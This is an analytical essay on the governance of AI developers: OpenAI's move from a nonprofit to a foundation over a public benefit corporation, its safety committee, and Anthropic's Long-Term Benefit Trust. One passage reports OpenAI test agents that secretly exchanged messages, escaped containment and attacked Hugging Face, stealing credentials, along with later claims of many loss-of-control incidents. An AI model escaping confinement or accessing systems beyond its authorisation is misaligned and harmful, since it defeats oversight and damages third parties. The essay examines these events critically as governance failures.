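The general partner and the holding company helped with one conflict, between investors and the mission. A company raising $13 billion would usually have to sell many votes, but OpenAI raised it without giving investors any vote for the nonprofit's board. The warnings to investors and the limits on directors' stakes were small bonding costs.

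OpenAI's intermediate entities did very little to control its managers. They added no group of supervisors comparable to the board of Novo Holdings, which sits between the foundation and the operating companies. The same six people controlled the whole chain, and three of them were executives whom the board was supposed to oversee. The nonprofit also seems to have had hardly any staff to help the board. Nadella acknowledged that he knew of no full-time employees there before March 2026.

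If managers bypassed the board when they launched ChatGPT, as Toner and McCauley claim, any resulting loss counts against the company under the reduce-or-relocate test, and the two extra entities did nothing to prevent it. Losses from the mishandled dismissal count against the holding layer because the directors' own failures caused them. The for-profit structure also gave employees equity. OpenAI needed the equity to recruit them, but it gave them a financial reason to oppose a board that put the company at risk.

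The nonprofit may have lost money as well. Schizer testified that the nonprofit gave up significant value in the 2023 Microsoft deal without adequately assessing what it got in return. OpenAI's lawyer replied that the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion and asked which part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer answered that it could have had more. The size of the stake doesn't rule out a bad deal, but Schizer had not valued OpenAI's technology, so he could not say how much the nonprofit had lost.

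In October 2024, investors provided $6.6 billion on terms that let them demand their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years, so they could press for that change without needing votes.

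## OpenAI since 2025: a foundation above a public benefit corporation

In October 2024, investors made their funding conditional on a restructuring of OpenAI. Two months later, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. In October 2025, after negotiating with two state attorneys general, it completed a different plan. The nonprofit kept control, gave up its claim to profits above the investors' caps, and received about a quarter of the company's shares.

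### The plan to end nonprofit control

Under the December 2024 plan, a public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the whole business. The nonprofit would hold some of the shares and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care and education. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) notes that the nonprofit would have had no more control than any other minority shareholder. Press reports in January 2025 valued its proposed stake at about $30 billion. That was 19% of OpenAI's most recent valuation of $157 billion, and 9% of the $340 billion valuation it was then seeking from investors.

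The plan would also have removed most public supervision. Attorneys general supervise charities, so they could question OpenAI's safety decisions only while a charity controlled those decisions.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024, when news of a conversion first appeared. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Her role partly answers Fried and Reiter's complaint that mission guardians are "agents without principals", although only Delaware's voters can replace her.

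California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also investigated. Former OpenAI employees and several campaign groups urged both officials to intervene, and on 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Jennings's office credits the decision to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI may also have wanted to fend off an unsolicited takeover bid from Musk. The Financial Times had reported in February that it was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit for that purpose. Such powers protect sitting directors from a hostile buyer regardless of their views on safety.

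Some opponents wanted more than formal nonprofit control. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged the two attorneys general to reject a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. It argued that the combined enterprise had functioned as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023.

### The October 2025 recapitalization

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the operating company became OpenAI Group PBC. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) valued the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. Microsoft received roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

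Not For Private Gain compared the result with the old structure and the first proposal.

| | Before October 2025 | December 2024 proposal | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors' duty | Mission first | At most, to balance mission and profit | Mission only for safety and security; otherwise to balance |
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | A minority shareholder's votes | Appoints directors; approves safety and security decisions |
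| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2%, by press reports, plus all profits above the caps | About $30 billion in shares, by press reports | 26% of the shares, plus a warrant |
| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | No special right | No right beyond the powers above |

As the last row shows, Microsoft's license no longer excludes AGI. This is a real loss, because the exclusion would have let the nonprofit keep the technology off the market if it thought that was best for humanity.

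Investors' profits no longer have a cap, because every holder now owns ordinary stock. The Foundation shares in all the gains from the start instead of waiting for investors to reach their caps, but it no longer collects everything above those caps.

To make up for part of this, the Foundation received a *warrant*, a contractual right to buy more shares at a set price. It pays off if OpenAI Group's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, which requires growth of about 16.6% a year. The further the price rises above that level, the more shares the Foundation gets, though OpenAI has not disclosed how many.

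Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the Foundation got a good deal. Not For Private Gain says the deal would be welcome if the stake and warrant together were worth roughly as much as the old claim, but calls this unlikely. The attorneys general saw more of the figures. Bonta agreed not to object, partly on the basis of OpenAI's assurance that the terms were financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit.

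### Who appoints and removes the directors

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through special Class N shares. Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General's Office (2025) signed with OpenAI, these shares give the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or, with limited exceptions, issue new shares that carry a vote for directors.

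According to Not For Private Gain, the company's charter also lets other shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share voted and the Foundation objected, its opponents would need about 90% of the shares it does not own, which they could not reach without Microsoft. Even if investors removed a director for being too cautious, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

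The memorandum lets the OpenAI Foundation's board decide whether to give up the Class N shares, and with them its control of the company, whereas the Novo Nordisk Foundation's articles forbid it to sell its controlling shares. The OpenAI Foundation must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a material reduction in its Class N rights. The memorandum does not let him veto these changes, but the notice gives him time to go to court.

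California's attorney general has more commitments to enforce than most attorneys general do. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions by OpenAI, and the San Francisco Superior Court can hear disputes about the California agreement. Senior executives must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. The Foundation also pays for experts he hires to review major transactions. Under the reduce-or-relocate test, these are monitoring costs of the holding layer, and they look small beside the Foundation's $130 billion stake.

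### The rule that only the mission counts

On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's charter forbids directors to consider "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest" besides the mission. For these decisions, the rule replaces the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors to balance competing interests. If safety staff ask for three more months of testing, the directors must decide without considering the effect on shareholders.

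The rule's reach depends largely on what counts as a safety or security issue, which OpenAI has not publicly defined. For example, Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not expressly covering lobbying. Directors can still argue that making money serves the mission, since revenue pays for research. A director could also sincerely believe that humanity benefits when a useful model comes out sooner.

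OpenAI's mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, does little to settle such arguments. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) expects that holding either board accountable for safety will be hard when neither organization's mission explicitly mentions safety. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, quotes similar promises from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so companies with very different structures evidently find such wording easy to accept.

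### The safety committee's powers

The rule takes effect mainly through the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board that can halt a release even when a model passes the company's own risk thresholds. The memorandum also requires a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. Neither that contract nor the September 2024 board resolution setting out the committee's authority is public, so outsiders don't know which decisions the company must submit to the committee.

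Poor information badly weakened the board that dismissed Altman in 2023, and the agreements partly address this problem. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as an observer. He receives whatever the company's directors regularly receive, and any other safety information they see. But this gives him no more information than the directors, who also depend on what executives choose to tell them.

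A less noticed clause that may matter more requires OpenAI Group to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research access and technology it reasonably needs. The Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. It could therefore insist that the committee have its own full-time investigators, which the 2023 directors apparently lacked, so the Foundation is largely responsible if the committee has none.

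### Board overlap and the 2026 deadlines

The Foundation's board is supposed to supervise a company board made up of mostly the same people. In October 2025, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, served on both boards, and Kolter was the exception. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and keeps the mission and commercial success together. Fama and Jensen would have favored more separation, since they thought different people should propose and approve decisions.

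The agreements gave OpenAI a year to add a second director who served only the Foundation. It appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he also joined the safety committee and became a nonvoting observer on the company's board.

Christiano's appointment clearly meets Delaware's version of the requirement, which called for at least two directors outside the company's board. California's version is more ambiguous. It required "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only the nonprofit (NFP), which could mean that someone already on the board in 2025 had to leave the company's board. On that reading, appointing a newcomer would not be enough. The critical review *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that OpenAI met the minimum, and Bonta may well agree.

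Adding a newcomer reduced the overlap less than moving an existing director would have. In July, the Foundation had also appointed two bank executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. This raised the number of shared directors from seven to nine, but their proportion of the Foundation's board fell from 88% to 82% because that board had grown to 11 members.

Christiano still changes the committee considerably. He once led alignment research (making AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI and later founded a nonprofit alignment research center. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at about 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable. Few companies put such a public critic on the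 committee that can stop their products. But any committee members besides him and Kolter also sit on the company's board, and the two of them cannot outvote the other nine directors.

The agreements also require the shared directors to receive training on their separate duties to each organization. The company's own chief compliance officer gives the training with outside lawyers.

OpenAI Group promised to publish a report on its mission at least once a year, although Delaware law lets a PBC report privately to its stockholders every two years. OpenAI had not published a report when the group Not For Private Gain reviewed its record in September 2026. The group expected the first one soon after the restructuring's anniversary in late October.

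### What Musk's lawsuit revealed about the committee

Most of the evidence about how the committee uses its power comes from the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Kolter testified in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee also caused delays on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody at the company had resisted.

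The testimony shows that a holding layer at an AI developer has used its authority over releases, which no one has shown for DeepMind's Ethics Board. But Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that the public does not know when or why the committee intervened. The committee existed before the 2025 agreements, so its formal requests may predate them. A week's wait for missing test results would be much less impressive than a three-month delay that lost OpenAI a major customer. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything they strongly opposed.

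The attorneys general allowed the restructuring without settling Musk's claims. The California memorandum binds only the state and OpenAI, and it expressly leaves rights in other litigation unchanged. In deciding not to object, Bonta did not rule that OpenAI had kept its promises to early donors such as Musk.

EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic organizations, asked Bonta in May 2026 to revisit the agreement in light of new evidence from the trial, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Bonta cannot end the memorandum without OpenAI's consent. However, his promise not to object was conditional on OpenAI having left out no material facts, so evidence of an omission might let him reopen the matter.

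### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Not For Private Gain's September report reconstructs the events. Agents that should have been isolated from one another had been exchanging messages since May. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible.

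The committee's known interventions all concerned releases, but this attack happened during testing. The committee's mandate covers development as well as deployment, so it could have asked how OpenAI confined and monitored the models. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew of the earlier warnings. Under the reduce-or-relocate test, the loss counts against the company if managers did not tell the committee, and against the Foundation if the committee knew and let the tests continue.

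Not For Private Gain also criticizes the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. The framework dated from April 2025 and did not mention the new structure. It also lacked safeguards for models at the "critical" level of risk, because OpenAI had planned to write them before any model reached that level. OpenAI then rated the cyber capabilities of Astra, a model it had not yet released, as critical without having updated the framework. In August, it announced that it would add safeguards and update the framework. Not For Private Gain gives OpenAI some credit for this, but argues that a policy written after a serious incident does not serve its purpose.

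The group also found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff to help it oversee the company. The Foundation had no chief executive and made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly for grants and general operations. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". That is an odd description of a body that can stop the company's releases, though he was answering a question about safety research and may not have been giving his whole view of the Foundation.

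Some of OpenAI's actions since then answer these criticisms. Christiano's appointment addressed the complaint about a second independent director and added technical expertise. In September, OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reports that it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work and brought in outside researchers to evaluate its models. These steps required sacrifices and count in favor of the company's managers. They are weaker evidence about the Foundation, because OpenAI described the pause as the company's own decision.

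Bonta sued in November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he named both the Foundation and OpenAI Group as defendants. He alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but publicly disclosed only 27. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he blamed a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, a company spokesperson said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, though Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case the most serious.

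The reported claims rest on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which Bonta could also use against a developer with no charity above it. He is asking for court orders, civil penalties and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. He has also sued the Foundation, which at least makes it share the legal risk of the company's conduct.

### Scoring the Foundation on the Danish index

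Hansmann and Thomsen's index gives a rough comparison with other foundation-owned companies. OpenAI would score as follows in December 2026.

| Feature | Position at OpenAI | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Board separation | Nine Foundation directors sit on the company's board; the limit for a point is two | 0 |
| Private outside owners | Microsoft, employees and other investors own most of the shares | 1 |
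| Listed shares | None yet | 0 |
| Multiple companies | The Foundation controls one business group | 0 |
| Separate premises | A point only if the Foundation has its own address | 0 or 1 |
| General charitable purpose | It funds broad charitable work, but its formal mission concerns AGI | 0 or 1 |

The total is between one and three, and the Danish average was 2.1. The Foundation might not have qualified for the study, because Hansmann and Thomsen required foundations to hold more than half the votes, and it owns only a quarter of the ordinary shares. Its power comes from a special right to appoint directors.

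An average score is not very reassuring here. The only point OpenAI is certain to earn is for having outside investors, whose influence the Foundation is supposed to limit. The index concerns profitability, which a developer might raise by cutting a safety test short. Danish breweries didn't need a mission-only rule or the power to halt a release, and the index doesn't count either one.

Board separation is the feature most relevant to safety. At OpenAI, only two of the Foundation's eleven directors do not sit on the company's board. If seven of the other nine left the company's board, the score would rise by just one point, but the Foundation would be much better placed to disagree with the company.

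### Whether a large stake makes the Foundation a better monitor

Taylor says the Foundation's stake helps the mission because the company's success pays for charitable work. The stake also gives the Foundation a reason to watch managers closely. If they waste $1 billion, the Foundation loses about $260 million, whereas a trust with votes but no shares would lose nothing.

This could help with conflicts of interest, which harm both the Foundation and other investors. *OpenAI Report Card* cites a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes. Such a contract may be good for OpenAI, but someone without a stake in Cerebras should check the price. The nondistribution constraint stops the Foundation from paying its surplus to its directors, but it doesn't stop them from profiting when the company does business with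 firms in which they hold stakes. Because Altman and D'Angelo also sit on the Foundation's board, its financial interest will protect it only if the other directors are willing to question them.

The Foundation's stake, however, gives it a reason not to delay a model. If three more months of testing reduced the company's value by 1%, or $5 billion at the October 2025 valuation, the Foundation's stake would lose $1.3 billion in value. That is more than the $1 billion minimum it planned in March 2026 to spend over the following year. Even directors who weren't greedy could hesitate, because the money might have paid for medical research.

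The mission-only rule does not clearly resolve this conflict. The Foundation is a stockholder, so its wealth is one of the financial interests that directors must ignore in safety decisions. But the same wealth pays for work that advances the mission, so directors could argue that it is relevant. Safety committee members would be less tempted to consider the Foundation's wealth if they had no responsibility for its grants or investments. Holmstrom and Milgrom's work on job design supports separating these responsibilities.

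The warrant could make the Foundation less cautious than other shareholders. Suppose, with invented figures, that a share costs $1 today and the warrant lets the Foundation buy shares at $10 in 15 years. A careful strategy would make each share worth $8. A reckless one would make it worth either $14 or nothing, with equal probability, for an average of $7. Other shareholders should prefer the careful strategy. But the right to buy one more share is worth nothing under the careful strategy and $2 on average under the reckless one. If the warrant covered more than half as many shares as the Foundation already owns, the reckless strategy would give the Foundation more money on average.

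Not For Private Gain similarly objects that the tenfold target may bias the committee toward speed. However, the old right to profits above the caps had much the same defect because it paid the nonprofit only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable. The restructuring added a large stake that also pays off at lower company valuations. The Foundation therefore has more to lose from a disaster that ruins the company, but it still has little financial reason to prevent harm that falls mainly on other people.

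The stake probably makes the Foundation better at preventing wasted money but worse at preventing haste. It also leaves it with the familiar problem of hoarding. The Foundation's shares in OpenAI were worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, so $1 billion of spending is about 0.5% of their value. A US private foundation with the same assets would have to distribute at least 5%, or about $10 billion.

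### OpenAI's plans to list its shares

In June 2026, OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a public listing (AP, 2026). Altman later ruled out a listing that year, citing safety concerns, but said in November that OpenAI would eventually go public. Askanews' *OpenAI, Altman* reports that he considers some matters easier to handle in a private company while the industry faces crucial safety decisions.

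Investors expect a listing in 2027, and OpenAI is preparing for it. According to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*, Brockman told staff in December that revenue would be the company's most important business metric. He also told them to resist commercial pressures that "get in the way of the mission". Annualized revenue had stayed at roughly $50 billion since the end of September, about 20% below OpenAI's internal target. A board preparing to go public after a disappointing quarter may find it harder to approve a long delay.

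A listing need not weaken the Foundation's formal control, because new investors could buy shares without the Class N rights. But selling new shares would reduce the Foundation's 26% stake, making it slightly easier for others to gather the two-thirds vote needed to remove a director. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the safety committee's contract will survive a listing.

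A listing on a national exchange would let smaller shareholders sue over the balancing duty by cutting the stake they need from 2% of the shares to $2 million worth. That would help campaigners, but also investors who think the board has been too cautious.

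## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Like OpenAI, Anthropic has a body above it that investors do not choose, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees elect some of Anthropic's directors and leave the decisions to them, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit directors ran the business themselves. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. TIME reported in May 2024 that he told them it could not.

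### The 2023 design

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) whose charter commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Israel told TIME that this status gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate".

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains why the company created "a different kind of stockholder", with votes but no financial interest in the company. Customers and suppliers can bargain with an AI developer over prices and terms, but other people its models might harm have no contract with it. Only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors.

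An early version of the trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, appeared in Anthropic's 2021 investment documents. In 2023 the company replaced it with a purpose trust, the form Patagonia uses, which has seats for five trustees. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who advised Anthropic on the design, compare this to how a hospital's directors choose one another. They add that the trustees must consider the views of the company's directors and chief executive before appointing anyone.

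The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some directors. The stock pays no dividends and would receive nothing if the company closed. The trust would therefore lose no money if a safety delay reduced Anthropic's value, whereas the OpenAI Foundation bears about a quarter of any fall in OpenAI's value.

The trustees' legal purpose closely matches the balancing duty of the company's directors. Fried and Reiter point out that the trustees and the directors they elect never have to ignore profit and may always put it first. Anthropic has no equivalent of OpenAI's mission-only rule for safety decisions.

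The trust gained its seats in stages, starting with the power to elect one of five directors. The second seat was due in May 2026 or once Anthropic had raised $5 billion, whichever came first. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, the third was due in May 2027 or eight months after the total reached $6 billion. Anthropic argued that a young company often works best with few parties to consult, and that phasing in the seats would leave time to correct an experimental structure. Anthropic raised the money years ahead of the fixed dates. By TIME's account, the trust was due its second seat in July 2024 and its third that November, which would give it a majority.

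### Electing directors instead of vetoing decisions

Anthropic's trustees cannot veto a release, as OpenAI's safety committee can. Anthropic expected its board to make the most important decisions and the trustees to focus on extreme events, staying out of ordinary commercial strategy. For example, the trustees could ensure that executives had a reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of prioritizing the race to market.

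There is a good case for this division of labor. Trustees with other jobs will usually know less about a model than directors who regularly question the people building it. A veto works only on decisions that someone submits for approval, while a director who wants to keep a seat has a reason to consider the public benefit in every vote. The trustees also cannot dismiss the chief executive over a weekend because, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, they can do so only through the directors they elect.

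The trustees may act too late to stop a decision by the board. Suppose the board votes to release a model without the three months of testing that the company's safety staff want. The trustees could remove the directors who voted for the release, apparently at any time and without giving a reason, and elect others who might reverse it. But the model could be on sale before the new directors met. The company must give the trustees advance notice of certain major actions, but Fried and Reiter found that the notice period for some large transactions is only five days.

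Even with a majority of the seats, the trust's directors also lacked full control. Under the charter that Fried and Reiter examined, some matters could require the approval of either the preferred stockholders' director or at least 61% of the board. The trust's four seats on what is now a seven-member board are 57%. An unpublished agreement with investors lists these matters. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous forum writer loops (2026) reports that the charter no longer contained this rule by October 2026, but thinks the investors' agreement probably still gives the preferred stockholders' director some powers.

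### Delays in filling the board seats

The trust took much longer to use its seats than to earn them.

| Date | Event | Seats the trust could fill | Directors in office whom it had appointed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jay Kreps, chief executive of the data company Confluent, joins | 1 of 5 | 1 |
| July 2024 | Second seat falls due | 2 of 5 | 1 |
| November 2024 | Third seat falls due | 3 of 5 | 1 |
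| May 2025 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, joins | 3 of 5 | 2 |
| February 2026 | Chris Liddell, former finance chief of Microsoft, joins | A majority | Probably 3 |
| April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joins | 4 of 7 | 4 |
| May 2026 | Kreps resigns | 4 of 7 | 3 |

The trust appointed Jay Kreps, according to Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*. Its second appointment, of Hastings, came ten months after the seat fell due, going by the date in Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). The trust had a right to a board majority from November 2024 but did not have one until Narasimhan joined 17 months later, an appointment reported in Tarre's *Anthropic appoints Novartis Chief Executive Officer to board* (2026).

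Anthropic did not explain the delays in its announcements. Suitable directors are hard to find, and a poor choice could do more harm than an empty seat. The trust was also short of trustees for much of this time. Still, founders and investors had more say on the board during those 17 months than they would have had under the 2023 design.

The trust's majority on the board lasted about a month, until Kreps resigned. The board then had three directors elected by the trust and three elected by other stockholders. As of 7 October 2026, the trust had not filled the vacancy. According to loops, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest.

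Sources disagree about one of the trust's four appointees. Anthropic (2026) did not say who had appointed Liddell, and loops infers by elimination that the trust did. Fried and Reiter instead list him as the common stockholders' choice and count Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, as a trust appointee. loops's account fits Anthropic's statements better. If the trust had already appointed Daniela Amodei, she, Kreps and Hastings would have been a majority of the five directors in 2025. But when Narasimhan joined in 2026, Anthropic said the trust's appointees "now" made up a majority. If Fried and Reiter are right, one of the trust's seats belonged to an executive the board was supposed to supervise.

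### Who the trustees are and what they can find out

The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, is the only one of the five original trustees who remains. He runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Jason Matheny of the research organization RAND left in December 2023. Paul Christiano left before joining the US government's AI Safety Institute in April 2024, and he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security research center, became a trustee in 2025.

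In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had joined the trust and that Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson had finished their terms. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined later that year, bringing the trust to four trustees with one seat still empty.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that one-year terms and early departures make trustees unlikely to come to see themselves as "virtual owners", the attitude that Hansmann and Thomsen thought made Danish foundation directors effective. The short terms have mattered less than the paper predicted, since Bahl and Robinson stayed for more than two years and Shah is still a trustee. But needing reappointment every year could discourage trustees from causing trouble, particularly because the company's chief executive has a right to comment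 on appointments.

The trust has also lost technical knowledge, since nobody with a background like Christiano's in alignment research has replaced him. Anthropic says the current trustees have experience in global health, national security, law, policy and economics. Cuéllar helped lead a California working group on advanced AI models, but the trustees would probably still need help to judge whether a particular model was safe.

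The trustees depend on Anthropic for much of that help. Morley and colleagues describe an agreement under which the trustees may request any information or resources "reasonably appropriate" to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse, for example, to protect customers' confidential information or because the cost would clearly be out of proportion to the benefit. The right is broad as written, but trustees have to know what to ask for. It would not have helped the OpenAI directors who learned of ChatGPT's launch only afterwards.

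The directors the trustees elect are a second source of information. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. Neither is an AI researcher, but Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, which must have taught him a lot about judging when a product is safe enough to sell.

Anthropic says the trustees also advise its board and executives on critical decisions, especially about risks and effects on society. No public report shows that they have delayed or changed a release, or made the company give up revenue for safety. Kolter testified that his committee at OpenAI had formally requested two delays. The public record probably understates the influence of Anthropic's trustees, because they may have given important advice in private and nobody has questioned them under oath.

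### The investors' power to end the trust

Anthropic wanted a trust that investors could not easily undo, but it also expected to make mistakes in designing it. Its compromise was a "failsafe" that lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues write that the trustees could also agree on changes with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the company's directors.

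Anthropic and its lawyers confirmed in 2023 that the supermajority power existed and that the required vote would grow with the trust's power, but they did not give a number. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses an AI model to check its entries, quotes figures from an earlier version of Anthropic's charter. One route to changing the trust at first required 75%. Starting a year after the trust's final seat fell due (November 2025, by TIME's dates), a change required either a vote that included 75% of the founders' voting common stock or 85% of the total voting power.

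Those figures may not have been in force just before Anthropic filed to go public. Fried and Reiter, who reviewed the company's charters from 2021 onward, call the supermajority "unspecified". In the September 2026 charter, loops found no clause that let stockholders override the trust. That charter let Class T stock become ordinary stock only with the trust's consent. The failsafe must therefore be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The 85% threshold is best treated as a reported figure from an older document.

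Under an 85% rule, opponents would need more than 15% of the votes to block a change to the trust, and Anthropic's seven founders may well have been able to do so on their own. Fried and Reiter cite a February 2026 estimate that the founders each held about $7 billion of stock in a company worth $380 billion, or about 13% in total. That would have fallen just short if every share had a vote, but some investors' shares did not.

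If so, the trust's survival depended largely on the people it was meant to supervise. Outside investors could hardly have abolished it over the objections of Dario Amodei and his co-founders, but it would have been much more vulnerable if the founders had also turned against it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most other matters after the listing.

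### A safeguard for investors or a threat to the mission

Fried and Reiter call the supermajority power a "kill switch" and think it makes a crisis like those at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI much less likely. Trustees who know that investors can remove them should be less inclined to sacrifice a lot of money for an eccentric idea of the mission. Fried and Reiter accept that the power also makes trustees more likely to do too little. But they doubt investors would use it if humanity were really in danger, since investors would share the danger, and public criticism or government intervention might deter them.

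That reassurance is more convincing for human extinction than for more ordinary disasters. If a model helps someone shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer most of the harm, while investors lose money every month that testing delays a release. Investors could sincerely believe that trustees who insisted on more testing were being unreasonable. Anthropic's stated reason for creating the trust was the risks that fall on outsiders.

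*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post, argues that stockholders may be able to overrule or abolish the trust whenever it matters. Its strongest point is that outsiders cannot assess this power without knowing how large a stockholder vote it requires. Counting how often investors have used the power would not show how much it constrains the trustees, because trustees who fear it may avoid appointing a director whom investors would strongly dislike.

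The trust is not powerless, though. It has appointed directors, and a supermajority is difficult to assemble, especially if the founders have a large block of votes. OpenAI's experience also suggests that investors' votes may not be the greatest danger. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that employees with equity and the large technology companies that supply computing are "superstakeholders", who can push a developer toward profit whatever the trust does. Even without the failsafe, Anthropic's researchers could leave, or a cloud company could withhold its next investment.

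Secrecy makes both views hard to test. loops has asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and also a voting agreement that the trust appears to have signed, because the voting agreement might restrict whom the trustees can appoint. The public-benefit purpose in Anthropic's charter strengthens the case for publication, since the people the trust is supposed to benefit should be able to see its terms.

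Anthropic has defended the failsafe more than the secrecy about its voting threshold. In 2023, it called the trust an experiment and said such designs are rarely right on the first try. That is a good reason to allow amendments, but it doesn't explain why the public should not know how many votes an amendment requires. The October 2026 registration statement has a section on the company's governance and gives a fuller account of who votes on what.

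The public cannot enforce the Trust, as with other purpose trusts. The company can sue the trustees, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, another forum post, reports an independent person's opinion that this arrangement is normal in Delaware and matters only if the trustees break the rules, though its author had not verified that opinion. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes, however, that stockholders are unlikely to sue trustees for being too lax.

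### Whether the trust reduces agency costs or moves them

The trust costs little to run, so it needs to prevent only a little harm to reduce agency costs rather than just relocate them. Fried and Reiter understand that it receives a modest budget for expenses, and Anthropic says the trustees are paid only for their time and service. Giving up equity is a convincing bonding cost at a company that KSL expected to be worth $1.5 trillion when it listed. The trustees therefore have better incentives than executives with stock. Fama and Jensen would have approved of this, and of the fact that no trustee sits on the company's board.

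But flat pay gives the trustees little reason to work hard or risk a quarrel, as Tirole's model of supervisors predicts. The slow appointments are the clearest evidence of a problem within the trust. Between November 2024 and April 2026, the trustees had the right to elect a majority of the board and did not use it, so any harm that majority would have prevented counts against them.

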